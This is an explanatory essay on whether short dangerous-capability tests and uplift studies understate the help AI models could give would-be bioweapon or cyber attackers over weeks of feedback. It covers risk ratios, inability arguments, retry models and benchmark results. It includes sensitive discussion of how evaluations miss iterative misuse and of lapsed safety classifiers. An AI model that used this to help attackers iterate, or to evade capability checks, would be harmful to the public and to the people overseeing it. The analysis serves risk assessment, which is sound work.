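# Extended human-AI collaboration and single-session tests of dangerous capability

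## What short capability tests and uplift studies measure

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run some too. The results help determine who may use a model and what safeguards it needs. Most of the tests are short. A model answers a question, or works alone on a task for one session, and a person or a program grades the output.

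Someone set on misusing a model would probably try its advice, describe how it failed and ask again, perhaps for weeks. Extended collaboration is this kind of work spread over many sessions. Feedback is whatever the person tells the model about how an action turned out, such as a measurement, a photograph or an error message. Short tests include little or no feedback. It is hard to tell whether they therefore understate the help a model can give, partly because testers measure "help" in several ways.

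### One failed experiment, tested three ways

Suppose a student in a teaching laboratory wants to measure the protein in milk. The student uses a dye that turns bluer the more protein a sample contains, and an instrument reads the color. Every sample gives the same reading, including plain water. The dye may be too old, the instrument may be set to the wrong wavelength, or the student may have mixed up the dilutions.

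In a single-shot probe, a tester writes this problem up as a question, the model gives one answer, and a grader compares it with the correct one. Probes take little effort to run, and a tester can put the same thousand questions to every new model. But the tester already knows the fault and chooses which facts to include, while a real student might never think to mention the wavelength.

In a one-session agent task, the model gets the file of readings, the instrument's log, the written procedure and some software, and works alone until it has produced a corrected procedure. It can react to what its tools return, but this small amount of feedback all comes from the computer, and nobody tries the correction at the bench.

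An uplift study measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than comparable people do without it. Researchers might recruit 200 students who have all had the same failure and randomly give half of them an AI model and the internet, and the other half, the control arm, the internet alone. They then count how many in each group get a correct measurement. Studies usually use the internet for comparison because it is the easiest alternative to AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives this reason in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind AI chatbots.

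An uplift study can last an afternoon or several months, and participants can do the laboratory work or only write down how they would do it. Anthropic's planning trials gave people up to two days at a desk, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed novices through eight weeks in a laboratory. Even with a control arm, a short uplift study leaves out most of what extended collaboration would add.

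Another problem is that people in the control arm may use AI too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines now build AI into their results, and that participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after hours. Either makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured uplift. Participants have many more chances to use a chatbot at home when a study runs for weeks.

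The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a broad use, which covers any gain in human performance from access to AI, and a narrow one that the UK institute has used, which covers only harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has also used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human comparison.

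### Ratios and differences

Suppose that 20 of the 100 students with AI fix their measurement, and 10 of the 100 in the control arm. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it: 20% over 10%, or 2. The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, here 10 percentage points. (The vocabulary comes from medicine, where the event being counted is usually a bad one. In the milk example the "risk" is a success.)

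The risk ratio and risk difference can give quite different impressions of the same result. If the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the risk ratio is 2, but the risk difference is 0.1 percentage points. Estimating how many more people could do harm requires either the risk difference or both the risk ratio and the control group's success rate.

### From a failed proxy to a safe model

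Testers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the harmful one. For cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) starts from a risk model, an account of who might do what with the AI. It then turns the dangerous ability in that account into specific proxy tasks and measures performance on them with automated tests or human uplift experiments. Developers also turn to short proxy tasks because their time is limited. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment.

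What developers hope to get from a proxy is a negative result. If the model cannot do the easier thing, it cannot help with the harder one. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and lists the premises it needs. Most of them fit into one line, where "chance" means the chance that the model's help is enough for success:

chance (harmful task, real use) ≤ chance (proxy, real use) ≤ chance (proxy, test)

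If the quantity on the right is low, the quantity on the left must be at least as low. The left-hand inequality holds when the proxy is easier than the harm. The right-hand one holds when the test gives the model at least as much chance to help as real use would. Testers try to meet this second condition through elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They switch off the model's safeguards, allow it several attempts, or train it further on examples of the task. *Safety Cases* also requires that the red team, the testers who play the attacker, be about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies.

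The right-hand inequality could still fail over weeks of feedback. Suppose a probe includes one question about flat readings, and the model's answer is that the dye is old. The actual fault is the wavelength, so the model scores zero. A real student with the same model buys fresh dye, finds the readings unchanged and reports back. The model's next reply rules out the dye and requests the number the instrument is showing. By the second day the student has a working measurement, with help from a model that failed the probe. Better elicitation would not necessarily have raised the score, because the prompt lacked a fact about the bench. Five separate attempts at the question might have produced the right guess, but none could have used the finding that fresh dye changes nothing.

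The inequality can still hold in some cases. A tester may know far better than a novice how to question a model, and test conditions can be more generous than real life. The student may misread the instrument or leave out the one detail that matters. METR points out that a human trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists short artificial tasks among the threats to generalizing from a trial. This is a reason to doubt the measured size of an effect, but it doesn't show whether the real effect is larger or smaller.

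The argument also works only when a model fails the proxy, because a model that passes may still be useless for the real task, which is harder. This limit matters more each year because models now pass. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would work for early systems and stop working as capabilities grew. By February 2026, METR judged that benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) could no longer rule out biological risk on their own, because models outscored experts on most of them. Developers still rely on models failing proxies when they clear a weaker model for lighter safeguards and when they judge that a strong model falls short of some higher threshold.

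### Three claims that often run together

The claim that short tests understate the danger can mean that they understate the absolute chance that a person with AI succeeds, that they understate uplift (that person's advantage over someone without AI), or that they mislead about which models are more dangerous. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

The milk example shows how absolute success and uplift come apart. The figures below are invented.

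| Time allowed | With AI | Control arm | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One afternoon | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.0 | 10 points |
| Six weeks, if time helps both groups equally | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.25 | 10 points |
| Six weeks, if AI users gain more from the time | 50 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 3.3 | 35 points |

In both six-week cases, the afternoon test badly understated how often a student with AI would succeed. It understated uplift only in the bottom row. In the middle row, the risk difference is unchanged and the risk ratio is lower, because students without AI also learn from their failures, read more and ask around. People who base their arguments on a determined attacker's persistence tend to forget that an attacker without AI would persist too.

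Short tests may also rank models in the wrong order. One model might often identify the fault at the first attempt but repeat itself when it is wrong, while another starts worse but makes good use of each lab result. A short test would rank the first model higher, but six weeks of work might reverse the order. A developer could not correct a wrong order by setting stricter thresholds. Stricter thresholds could compensate if every model gained about equally from feedback, because short tests would then understate all of them but still rank them correctly.

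Records of long scientific collaborations, or of misuse on company platforms, can show what people manage to do with AI, which is evidence about absolute success. They usually have no control arm, so they provide little evidence about uplift. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, ideally at both a short and a long duration. To test the ranking claim, researchers would have to put several models through both short tests and extended work and check whether the models rank in the same order on both.

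### How the tests enter a developer's judgment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows the practical stakes of these tests. Anthropic sorts its models into protection levels. Models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) have stronger security against theft and run with classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations in real time and block dangerous content. Models at ASL-2 have lighter safeguards. To assess help with known chemical and biological weapons, the report presents evidence on Anthropic's most capable ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4.6, alongside evidence on its most capable ASL-2 model, Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence includes single-shot questions, agent tasks and a human trial.

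In the trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside experts graded the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25% of the available marks. People using Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people using Claude Opus 4, an earlier model than Opus 4.6, averaged 63%. Anthropic reports these results as uplift of 1.70 times and 2.53 times. The threshold for ASL-3 is 2.8 times.

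These are ratios of average scores, and a reader could easily take them for risk ratios. An uplift of 2.53 times does not mean that people with Opus 4 were two and a half times as likely to succeed. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so if success means a plan without any, nobody succeeded, the risk difference was zero, and there is no risk ratio to compute. Which figure to worry about depends on whether a half-correct plan is most of the way to a working one, and marks on a rubric cannot settle that. The confusion spreads when studies appear side by side: *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the 2.53 in the same column as a 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy from a study with different tasks and different scoring. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

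The result for Opus 4 was also imprecise. Anthropic gives the 63% a margin of 13 points either way. If the control score is held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, a range that includes the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.1, entirely below the threshold, and the ASL-2 models also scored below the threshold on the agent tasks. Anthropic therefore kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. In practice, this is an inability argument, which holds only if several weeks with Sonnet 4 would not give a novice much more of an advantage than two days did.

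Anthropic did not repeat the human trial for Opus 4.6. It judges its models' relative capability by comparing their automated scores, and reserves the expensive human trials for models behind the frontier whose capability level is in doubt. This works if short tests rank models correctly. Their rankings do not always match Anthropic's own. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 outscored Opus 4.6 on one of the agent tasks, though one such reversal could easily be noise.

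Anthropic concedes that strong test results are hard to translate into help with "a complex project end-to-end over the course of months". It gives three reasons: it is uncertain who the attackers would be and how skilled, experts disagree about tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words), and the tests use proxies. It does not list feedback as a reason, although in 2025 it had said that a model, unlike a website, can help with difficulties in real time. It had also said that year that its planning trials leave out the attacker's persistence.

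Anthropic's overall rating in February for the risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible", which depended as much on the safeguards as on the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August 2026, without a new capability test, after discovering that its classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

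For the most capable models, the debate has since moved to novel weapons and better-resourced attackers. In mid-2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judged it to be below the threshold for novel ones, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also changed this threshold between February and August in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" better-resourced attackers, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

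Interaction length is now an explicit part of the dispute. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as holding that sustained interactions with a model raise the risk more than single ones do, and that the model's poor strategic judgment limits what anyone could get from one exchange. Mowshowitz accepts that sustained use is probably worse but thinks the company is too relaxed about single answers, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few points, and one good answer could remove the obstacle. A single-shot probe measures roughly the right thing for such an attacker, but it is much less informative about someone who faces a long series of steps and will fail at many of them more than once.

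## How repeated exchange can raise or lower the chance of success

A person can fail at any step of a long project, so the chance of finishing depends heavily on whether they can retry failed steps. A small probability model shows how much retries matter. A project has n steps, all of which must work. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the person can make up to r attempts per step. After a failed attempt, the person notices and reports the failure with probability d, and then tries again. If the failure goes unnoticed, the person builds the next step on a bad result and the project fails.

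The chance of completing a step on the first attempt is p. Completing it on the second takes a failure, a report of that failure and then a success, which has probability (1 − p) × d × p. Each further attempt multiplies this by another (1 − p) × d. The chance s of completing the step is the sum of these terms:

s = p × (1 + x + x² + … + x^(r−1)), where x = (1 − p) × d

The chance of completing the whole project is s^n. For people without AI, "reporting" a failure means noticing it and trying again. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an equivalent formula for a different problem, in which a computer draws many answers from an AI model and an unreliable checker picks one to submit.

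The numbers used in the formula below are illustrative. Nobody has measured p, d or r for a real attempt at serious harm, and the results are not estimates of risk.

### The control arm retries too

Suppose a project has five steps, and assume for now that people notice every failure (d = 1). Each attempt at a step succeeds 50% of the time with AI and 30% without it.

| Attempts allowed per step | With AI | Control arm | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
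|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.24% | 13 | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 51% | 12% | 4.2 | 39 points |
| 4 | 72% | 25% | 2.9 | 47 points |
| 10 | 99.5% | 87% | 1.1 | 13 points |

With one attempt per step, AI makes success 13 times as likely, but only about 3 more people in 100 succeed. With three attempts, that ratio falls by two-thirds, because people in the control arm also retry and have more failures to repair. The difference in success rates, however, grows more than tenfold. It keeps growing up to four attempts and then shrinks, because with enough attempts almost everyone finishes.

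The choice between the two measures could change a developer's verdict. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4, it had an upper limit as well as its 2.8-fold threshold, and treated uplift of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Both limits apply to average marks, so they are only loosely comparable with success rates. Still, the one-attempt ratio of 13 is far above the upper limit and the three-attempt ratio of 4.2 is below it, even though far more people succeed with three attempts.

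Estimates of total harm depend on how much the chance of success changes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts from the number of people who could do the necessary laboratory work. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could do it by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to about 11%, and helps attackers plan. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

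An attacker's persistence could affect two factors in risk models for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage. Restarting a whole attack adds to the number of attempts, while retrying a step within an attack raises the chance of success by an amount that is hard to estimate from a short test. The experts in that study estimated all four factors partly from AI benchmark scores, so any allowance for retries within an attack depended on their judgment.

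### Failures that nobody notices

If people using AI notice only 40% of their failures, their chance of finishing the project with three attempts per step drops from 51% to about 9%. More attempts would barely help, because people don't retry after failures they haven't noticed, and those are most of the failures. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of completing a step cannot exceed p / (1 − (1 − p) × d), which is 62.5% here, so the chance of completing all five steps cannot exceed about 9.5%.

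The effect on uplift depends on whose failures go unnoticed.

| Failures noticed, with three attempts per step | With AI | Control arm | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in both groups | 51% | 12% | 4.2 | 39 points |
| 40%, in both groups | 9.2% | 1.1% | 8.2 | 8 points |
| 40% with AI, all in the control arm | 9.2% | 12% | 0.75 | −3 points |
| All with AI, 40% in the control arm | 51% | 1.1% | 46 | 50 points |

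In the third row, people with AI do worse than people without it, even though each of their attempts is more likely to succeed. To break even, they must notice about half of their failures. In the last row, AI helps people recognize what went wrong, and the risk ratio rises to 46, compared with 13 when everyone had a single attempt. So retrying reduces AI's relative advantage only if AI does little to improve how people retry.

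In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) directly showed a ceiling on the gains from repeated attempts at programming tasks. They let AI models retry coding problems until their code passed a basic set of automatic checks, then ran a much stricter set. Weaker models more often got wrong code past the basic checks, and some could not match a stronger model's first attempt however many times they tried. When the researchers penalized wrong code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

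These were 2024 models, but the ceiling comes from how well people check results, so a better AI model does not remove it. In the five-step example, people in the control arm who notice 40% of their failures can never complete more than 42% of steps, while people with AI complete 50% at the first attempt. If the control arm notices every failure, it passes 50% by the second attempt. Likewise, weeks of use would let a weaker AI model catch up with a stronger one only where people can tell good results from bad.

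Anthropic used similar reasoning to score Claude Opus 4 on a set of unusual biology questions. The average score was 0.45, but taking the best of 30 answers to each question gave 0.81. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an adversary could not verify which answers were right. That is reasonable for someone who only reads the answers, but a person who can test some of them has a way to choose and would probably score somewhere between the two.

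### Failures that retrying cannot cure

The formula also treats retries as independent, with the same chance of success each time. Suppose instead that each step has a 20% chance of an error that retrying cannot fix, such as a false belief shared by the person and the AI model. Each step can then succeed at most 80% of the time, and the project at most 33% of the time, regardless of the number of attempts.

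A short test may not show how much repeated attempts would help. A 50% success rate on first attempts could mean that every step has a 50% chance of success, or that 20% of steps can never succeed and the rest succeed 62.5% of the time. With one attempt per step, a five-step project succeeds 3.1% of the time in both cases. With three attempts per step, it succeeds 51% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second.

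Research findings look more like the second case. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved the average mathematics problem on 27% of attempts. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Another small model tended to get stuck on the same problems, so switching chatbots may help less than it seems.

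Newer AI agents show some of the same pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Some of that agreement comes from repeated success, so it does not show how many failures retrying could never fix. In both datasets, each attempt also started afresh, with no information about what had gone wrong before. Feedback might fix some failures that repetition alone does not.

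Steps also differ in difficulty. *Who Should We Fear More* treats a biological attack as a chain of steps and identifies the hardest step as the main limit on who can succeed. Suppose four steps each work 90% of the time and a fifth works 5% of the time. One attempt at each step gives a 3.3% chance of finishing, about the same as in the earlier example with equal steps. Three attempts at each raise the chance to 14%, compared with 51% when the steps were equal. Raising the hard step's success rate to 50% would give a 33% chance without any retries. This supports Mowshowitz's worry about single answers.

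Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed that it does in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), treating a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, as in the formula when r is 1. Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton found in a new analysis that agents do better on very long tasks than a constant risk implies.

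Zhao objects that a plot of success against task length cannot show that the risk of failure declines during a task. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the long tasks that agents still complete will mostly be the easy ones. Average success then falls slowly with length even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Zhao compared repeated runs of the same task and found evidence against a declining risk for five frontier models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for human working time. Both results need assumptions that the data cannot confirm. For now, multiplying the success rates of short tasks gives an unreliable forecast for a long project, and the forecast could be too high or too low.

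### What could help and what could hurt

So far we have assumed that p and d stay the same from one attempt to the next. In extended collaboration they would probably change, which could raise or lower the chance of success. Each mechanism below implies a prediction that a study could test.

| Mechanism | Effect in the formula | What a study should find if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Correction from results | p rises with each attempt at a step | Retries with feedback succeed more often than the same number of fresh attempts |
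| A user who learns to ask | p and d rise over the weeks | AI users' advantage is larger on later tasks than on earlier ones of similar difficulty |
| Accumulated context | p rises at later steps | People who keep one running record with the AI model do better than people who start afresh each session |
| Repeated wrong advice | Some failures become incurable | Success levels off after a few rounds, and the same error keeps coming back |
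| A novice who cannot spot errors | d is low | Experts gain more from extra attempts than novices do, and a reliable test of each result narrows the gap |
| Misplaced trust | d is lower with AI than without it | AI users stay with a failing approach longer than the control arm does |

The three mechanisms for gain raise a person's absolute chance of success. Whether they also raise uplift depends on how fast the control group learns. Suppose AI users succeed on 50% of first attempts, 60% of second attempts and 70% of third attempts. They would finish the five-step project 73% of the time. If the control group succeeds on 30% of attempts throughout, it finishes 12% of the time and the risk ratio is 6.0. If it also improves by 10 points per attempt, it finishes 31% of the time and the ratio is 2.4, lower than if neither group had learned.

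Correction from results has the most direct support. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked AI models to revise flawed answers with and without real users' comments on them. The comments raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real conversations. Agreement was strong in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves and feedback raised the share fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

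The small model gained more from feedback than the larger one in both experiments, which narrowed the gap between them, though the small model remained behind. If that holds for harmful tasks, short tests understate the capability of weaker models more than that of stronger ones. This matters to a developer that approves weaker models for lighter safeguards.

Feedback helps because it contains information that the AI model lacks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models of that time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside help. Models still have some of this difficulty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, then showed both versions to a strong AI judge. The judge preferred the version that worked in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the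 small one.

There is less evidence for the other two gains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study of AI agents, found that newer agents were much better than a late-2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. They still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. A person at a laboratory bench can supply some of the clear feedback and information they need, and may get better at it with practice. A long shared record could help in the same way, but it can also carry an early mistake forward. Experiments on long conversations test this risk directly.

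However, AI models do not always use the feedback they get. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of correction from a second model that could see the right answer. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then slowed. On competition mathematics, even the best models finished 15 to 25% below what they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two wrong options, even though trying each option in turn would have led to the right one. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may use feedback better. If they do not, most of the benefit of a long collaboration would come in the first few exchanges on each problem.

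More detailed feedback also helped. One model in the same study scored about 27 points higher on competition mathematics when the feedback explained its error in detail than when it said only that the answer was wrong. A novice whose experiment has failed may be able to tell the model little more than that it failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the eight-week laboratory trial, suggests that novices may also fail to recognize incorrect answers or know what to ask next, and its participants did receive wrong advice. A second chatbot is a weak check on the first. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

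The formula understates novices' chance of success in one respect, because it treats every unnoticed failure as final. In practice, a person may notice a bad result two steps later and go back, having lost time and materials. That person would count as a failure in a study that ends after a day or two, but might still succeed in one that runs for weeks.

Misplaced trust is easy to confuse with inexperience, since both lead people to miss errors. Inexperience lowers success in both the AI group and the control group, so the risk ratio can stay high. Trust in a fluent but wrong AI answer affects only the AI group and can cancel its advantage. To separate the two, researchers could show both groups the same error, in an AI answer for one and on a web page for the other, and measure how long each group takes to abandon it.

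## Automated tests: questions, conversations and agent tasks

Automated tests have no human participants, so they cannot measure uplift. They can show how a model's own performance changes when it gets results back, receives information piecemeal, or works on a task for longer.

### Questions with one answer

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of single-shot troubleshooting questions in which the model has to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties. Scores have kept rising since. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's current flagship scored about 61%, against 21.6% for the experts, and it did about as well on a revised version that is harder to answer by shortcuts. SecureBio left out questions the model refused, so these scores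 measure the model's capability rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

The model scored nearly three times as high as the experts, so this test cannot support an inability argument. Like any single-shot test, it scores only the first answer, so it provides little evidence about iteration.

In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues gave models 750 life-science tasks written by experts and allowed one reply to each, with no clarification or correction. They concede that several turns are "arguably more reflective of real usage", but defend the single reply because it isolates performance on a self-contained problem. That is a good reason when comparing models. But the best of their five models passed 36% of the tasks, which is a poor guide to how many a scientist would eventually solve with its help. Risk assessments still use question sets like these. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6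 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, lists two sets of troubleshooting questions among its biological tests.

### One moment in a longer project

Two newer tests are each based on a single moment in real laboratory work. The first is relevant to whether a model can understand the feedback a person sends it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed runs that scientific papers tend to omit. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%.

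In one task, GPT-6 Astra overcounted the bacterial colonies on a plate by about 12%, missing some colonies and counting some empty spots. In another, it correctly told two patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples, and so picked the wrong colony. A user who counted the colonies would catch the first mistake, but the second is harder to catch because the model described the picture accurately. These results suggest that even when a person notices and reports a failure, the report can be of no use if the model misreads the photograph.

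The second test concerns what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Each agent received what the laboratory knew at the time and had to commit to a next step, which graders compared with the laboratory's actual decision on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. (The older LAB-Bench, which Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, announced for the research organization FutureHouse, is a different test: 2,457 questions on practical research tasks.)

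GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria that required stating what a measurement was, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then picked five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. The hints pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer, and it got all five decisions right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the experiment that would show whether a signal was causing cell death or merely accompanying it, but had ranked that experiment second. The hint for this task was to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a correlate.

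Each hinted task was run only once, but the agents probably succeeded because of the hints rather than luck. If a fresh attempt had a 30% chance of getting each decision right, which is generous for decisions that five agents had just got wrong, all five would be right about once in 400 tries. However, the people who wrote the hints knew the answers and had seen what the agents overlooked. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, also sells training data of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in a test that is hard but achievable.

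The result means that a person working with a model may not need to supply any knowledge of biology, because directing the model's attention can be enough. Experts do this out of habit, but whether a novice could depends on the hint. The hint about causes and bystanders is general advice that anyone could paste into every prompt. If a tester does so too, its effect counts as elicitation and a short test can capture it. Another hint was to judge a measurement by its whole distribution instead of its peak. To think of that, a person has to have looked at the trace and noticed something odd. LabBench therefore gives more reason to expect that short tests understate what experts can do with a model than that they understate what novices can do.

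### What a conversation costs

Experiments on conversation itself suggest that it can make models perform worse, whereas the evidence so far suggests that exchange with a person helps. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) took instructions that a model could carry out from a single prompt and split them into pieces. The model received either the whole instruction at once or one piece per turn from a simulated user. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts the drop in performance with split instructions at roughly 30%, even though the model had the same information by the end. The main cause was lower reliability. Models tended to guess at a full answer before they had all the facts and then build on the guess.

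Many other multi-turn benchmarks miss this because each turn sets a self-contained subtask. *SeDT* (2026), which tries to fix the problem, notes that such benchmarks overestimate how well models do when they must combine facts from several turns. Troubleshooting an experiment requires combining facts in this way. In the milk example, the flat reading, the fresh dye and the wavelength come up on different days and only make sense together.

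Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still do worse when the same information comes in pieces rather than in one prompt. They trained small models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, to do in conversation what the models could already do from a complete prompt, and this restored 92 to 100% of single-turn performance. *Intent Mismatch*, also from 2026, recovered much of the loss without retraining the main model, by rewriting the user's messages before they reached the model. A user could probably get some of the same benefit by occasionally writing up everything known so far and starting a new conversation with it.

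Scores also drop in real conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), models answered patients' medical questions and then their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 points on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, and the older GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This is weaker evidence than the split-instruction experiments, since follow-up questions may be harder. The results also bear on whether short tests rank models correctly, because Claude Haiku's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 14 points on the opening question to less than 2 on the first follow-up.

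It is unclear how far these results apply to extended collaboration. The split-instruction design deliberately keeps the information constant, so it isolates how much conversation harms performance and leaves out the main benefit, which is new information. A person working at a bench brings back facts that did not exist when the conversation began. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured something closer to that benefit when they found that users' comments raised the share of flawed answers that a model could fix. Running both comparisons on the same tasks could show which effect is larger.

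The simulated users are also unusually helpful. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the method to models that look up documents, and uses a chatbot to play the user. The chatbot has a list of the facts it hasn't yet revealed and adds at most one per turn. A novice has no such list, so a single-shot test with a complete, well-written prompt can overstate what a novice would get from the model, at least in the first few exchanges.

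### Sessions that last longer

Single-session agent tasks are now far longer than the short exercises of a few years ago. METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a person, though the model may need much less time.

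A single-session test can include a great deal of trial and error. An agent writing software can run its program, read the error message, change a line and run it again, hundreds of times if necessary, without anyone having to report the results to it. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers can be checked, and most of METR's tasks are in software, where checks are quick and require few resources.

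OpenAI has also tried to extend a single session to cover laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of an exploratory test by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out a simulated genetic engineering project on harmless stand-in organisms, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It operated simulated instruments, interpreted the data and had to recover from its own mistakes, with no steering after the start. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a lone attacker would be unlikely to have. OpenAI has not yet set a score that would count as worrying, so the test cannot currently settle any decision about safeguards.

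Such a test depends on where the simulated results come from. In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) replayed requests that real laboratories had made and let a language model play the laboratory. Given only a description of the task, the model returned results that departed from the real record 41% of the time. When it also had the laboratory's raw files, the rate fell to 14%. The rate was 2% for an agent that could search the files and run calculators fitted to the laboratory's data.

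Wan and Zhu used that last arrangement to build 52 tasks, most based on problems in one real laboratory's records. The tested agent designs its own experiments in plain language within a fixed budget, receives the readings and writes a report. A report that gets any core point wrong scores zero. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 45.0 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2.

Before each run, Opus 5.5 also wrote a plan for the whole task. Wan and Zhu checked which of the key decisions the plan contained, then how the run scored on the same decisions.

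| What the plan contained | Marks expected from the plan | Marks earned in the run |
|---|---|---|
| The decision in full | Full | 87% |
| Only the principle | Partial | 66% |
| Nothing about it | None | 62% |

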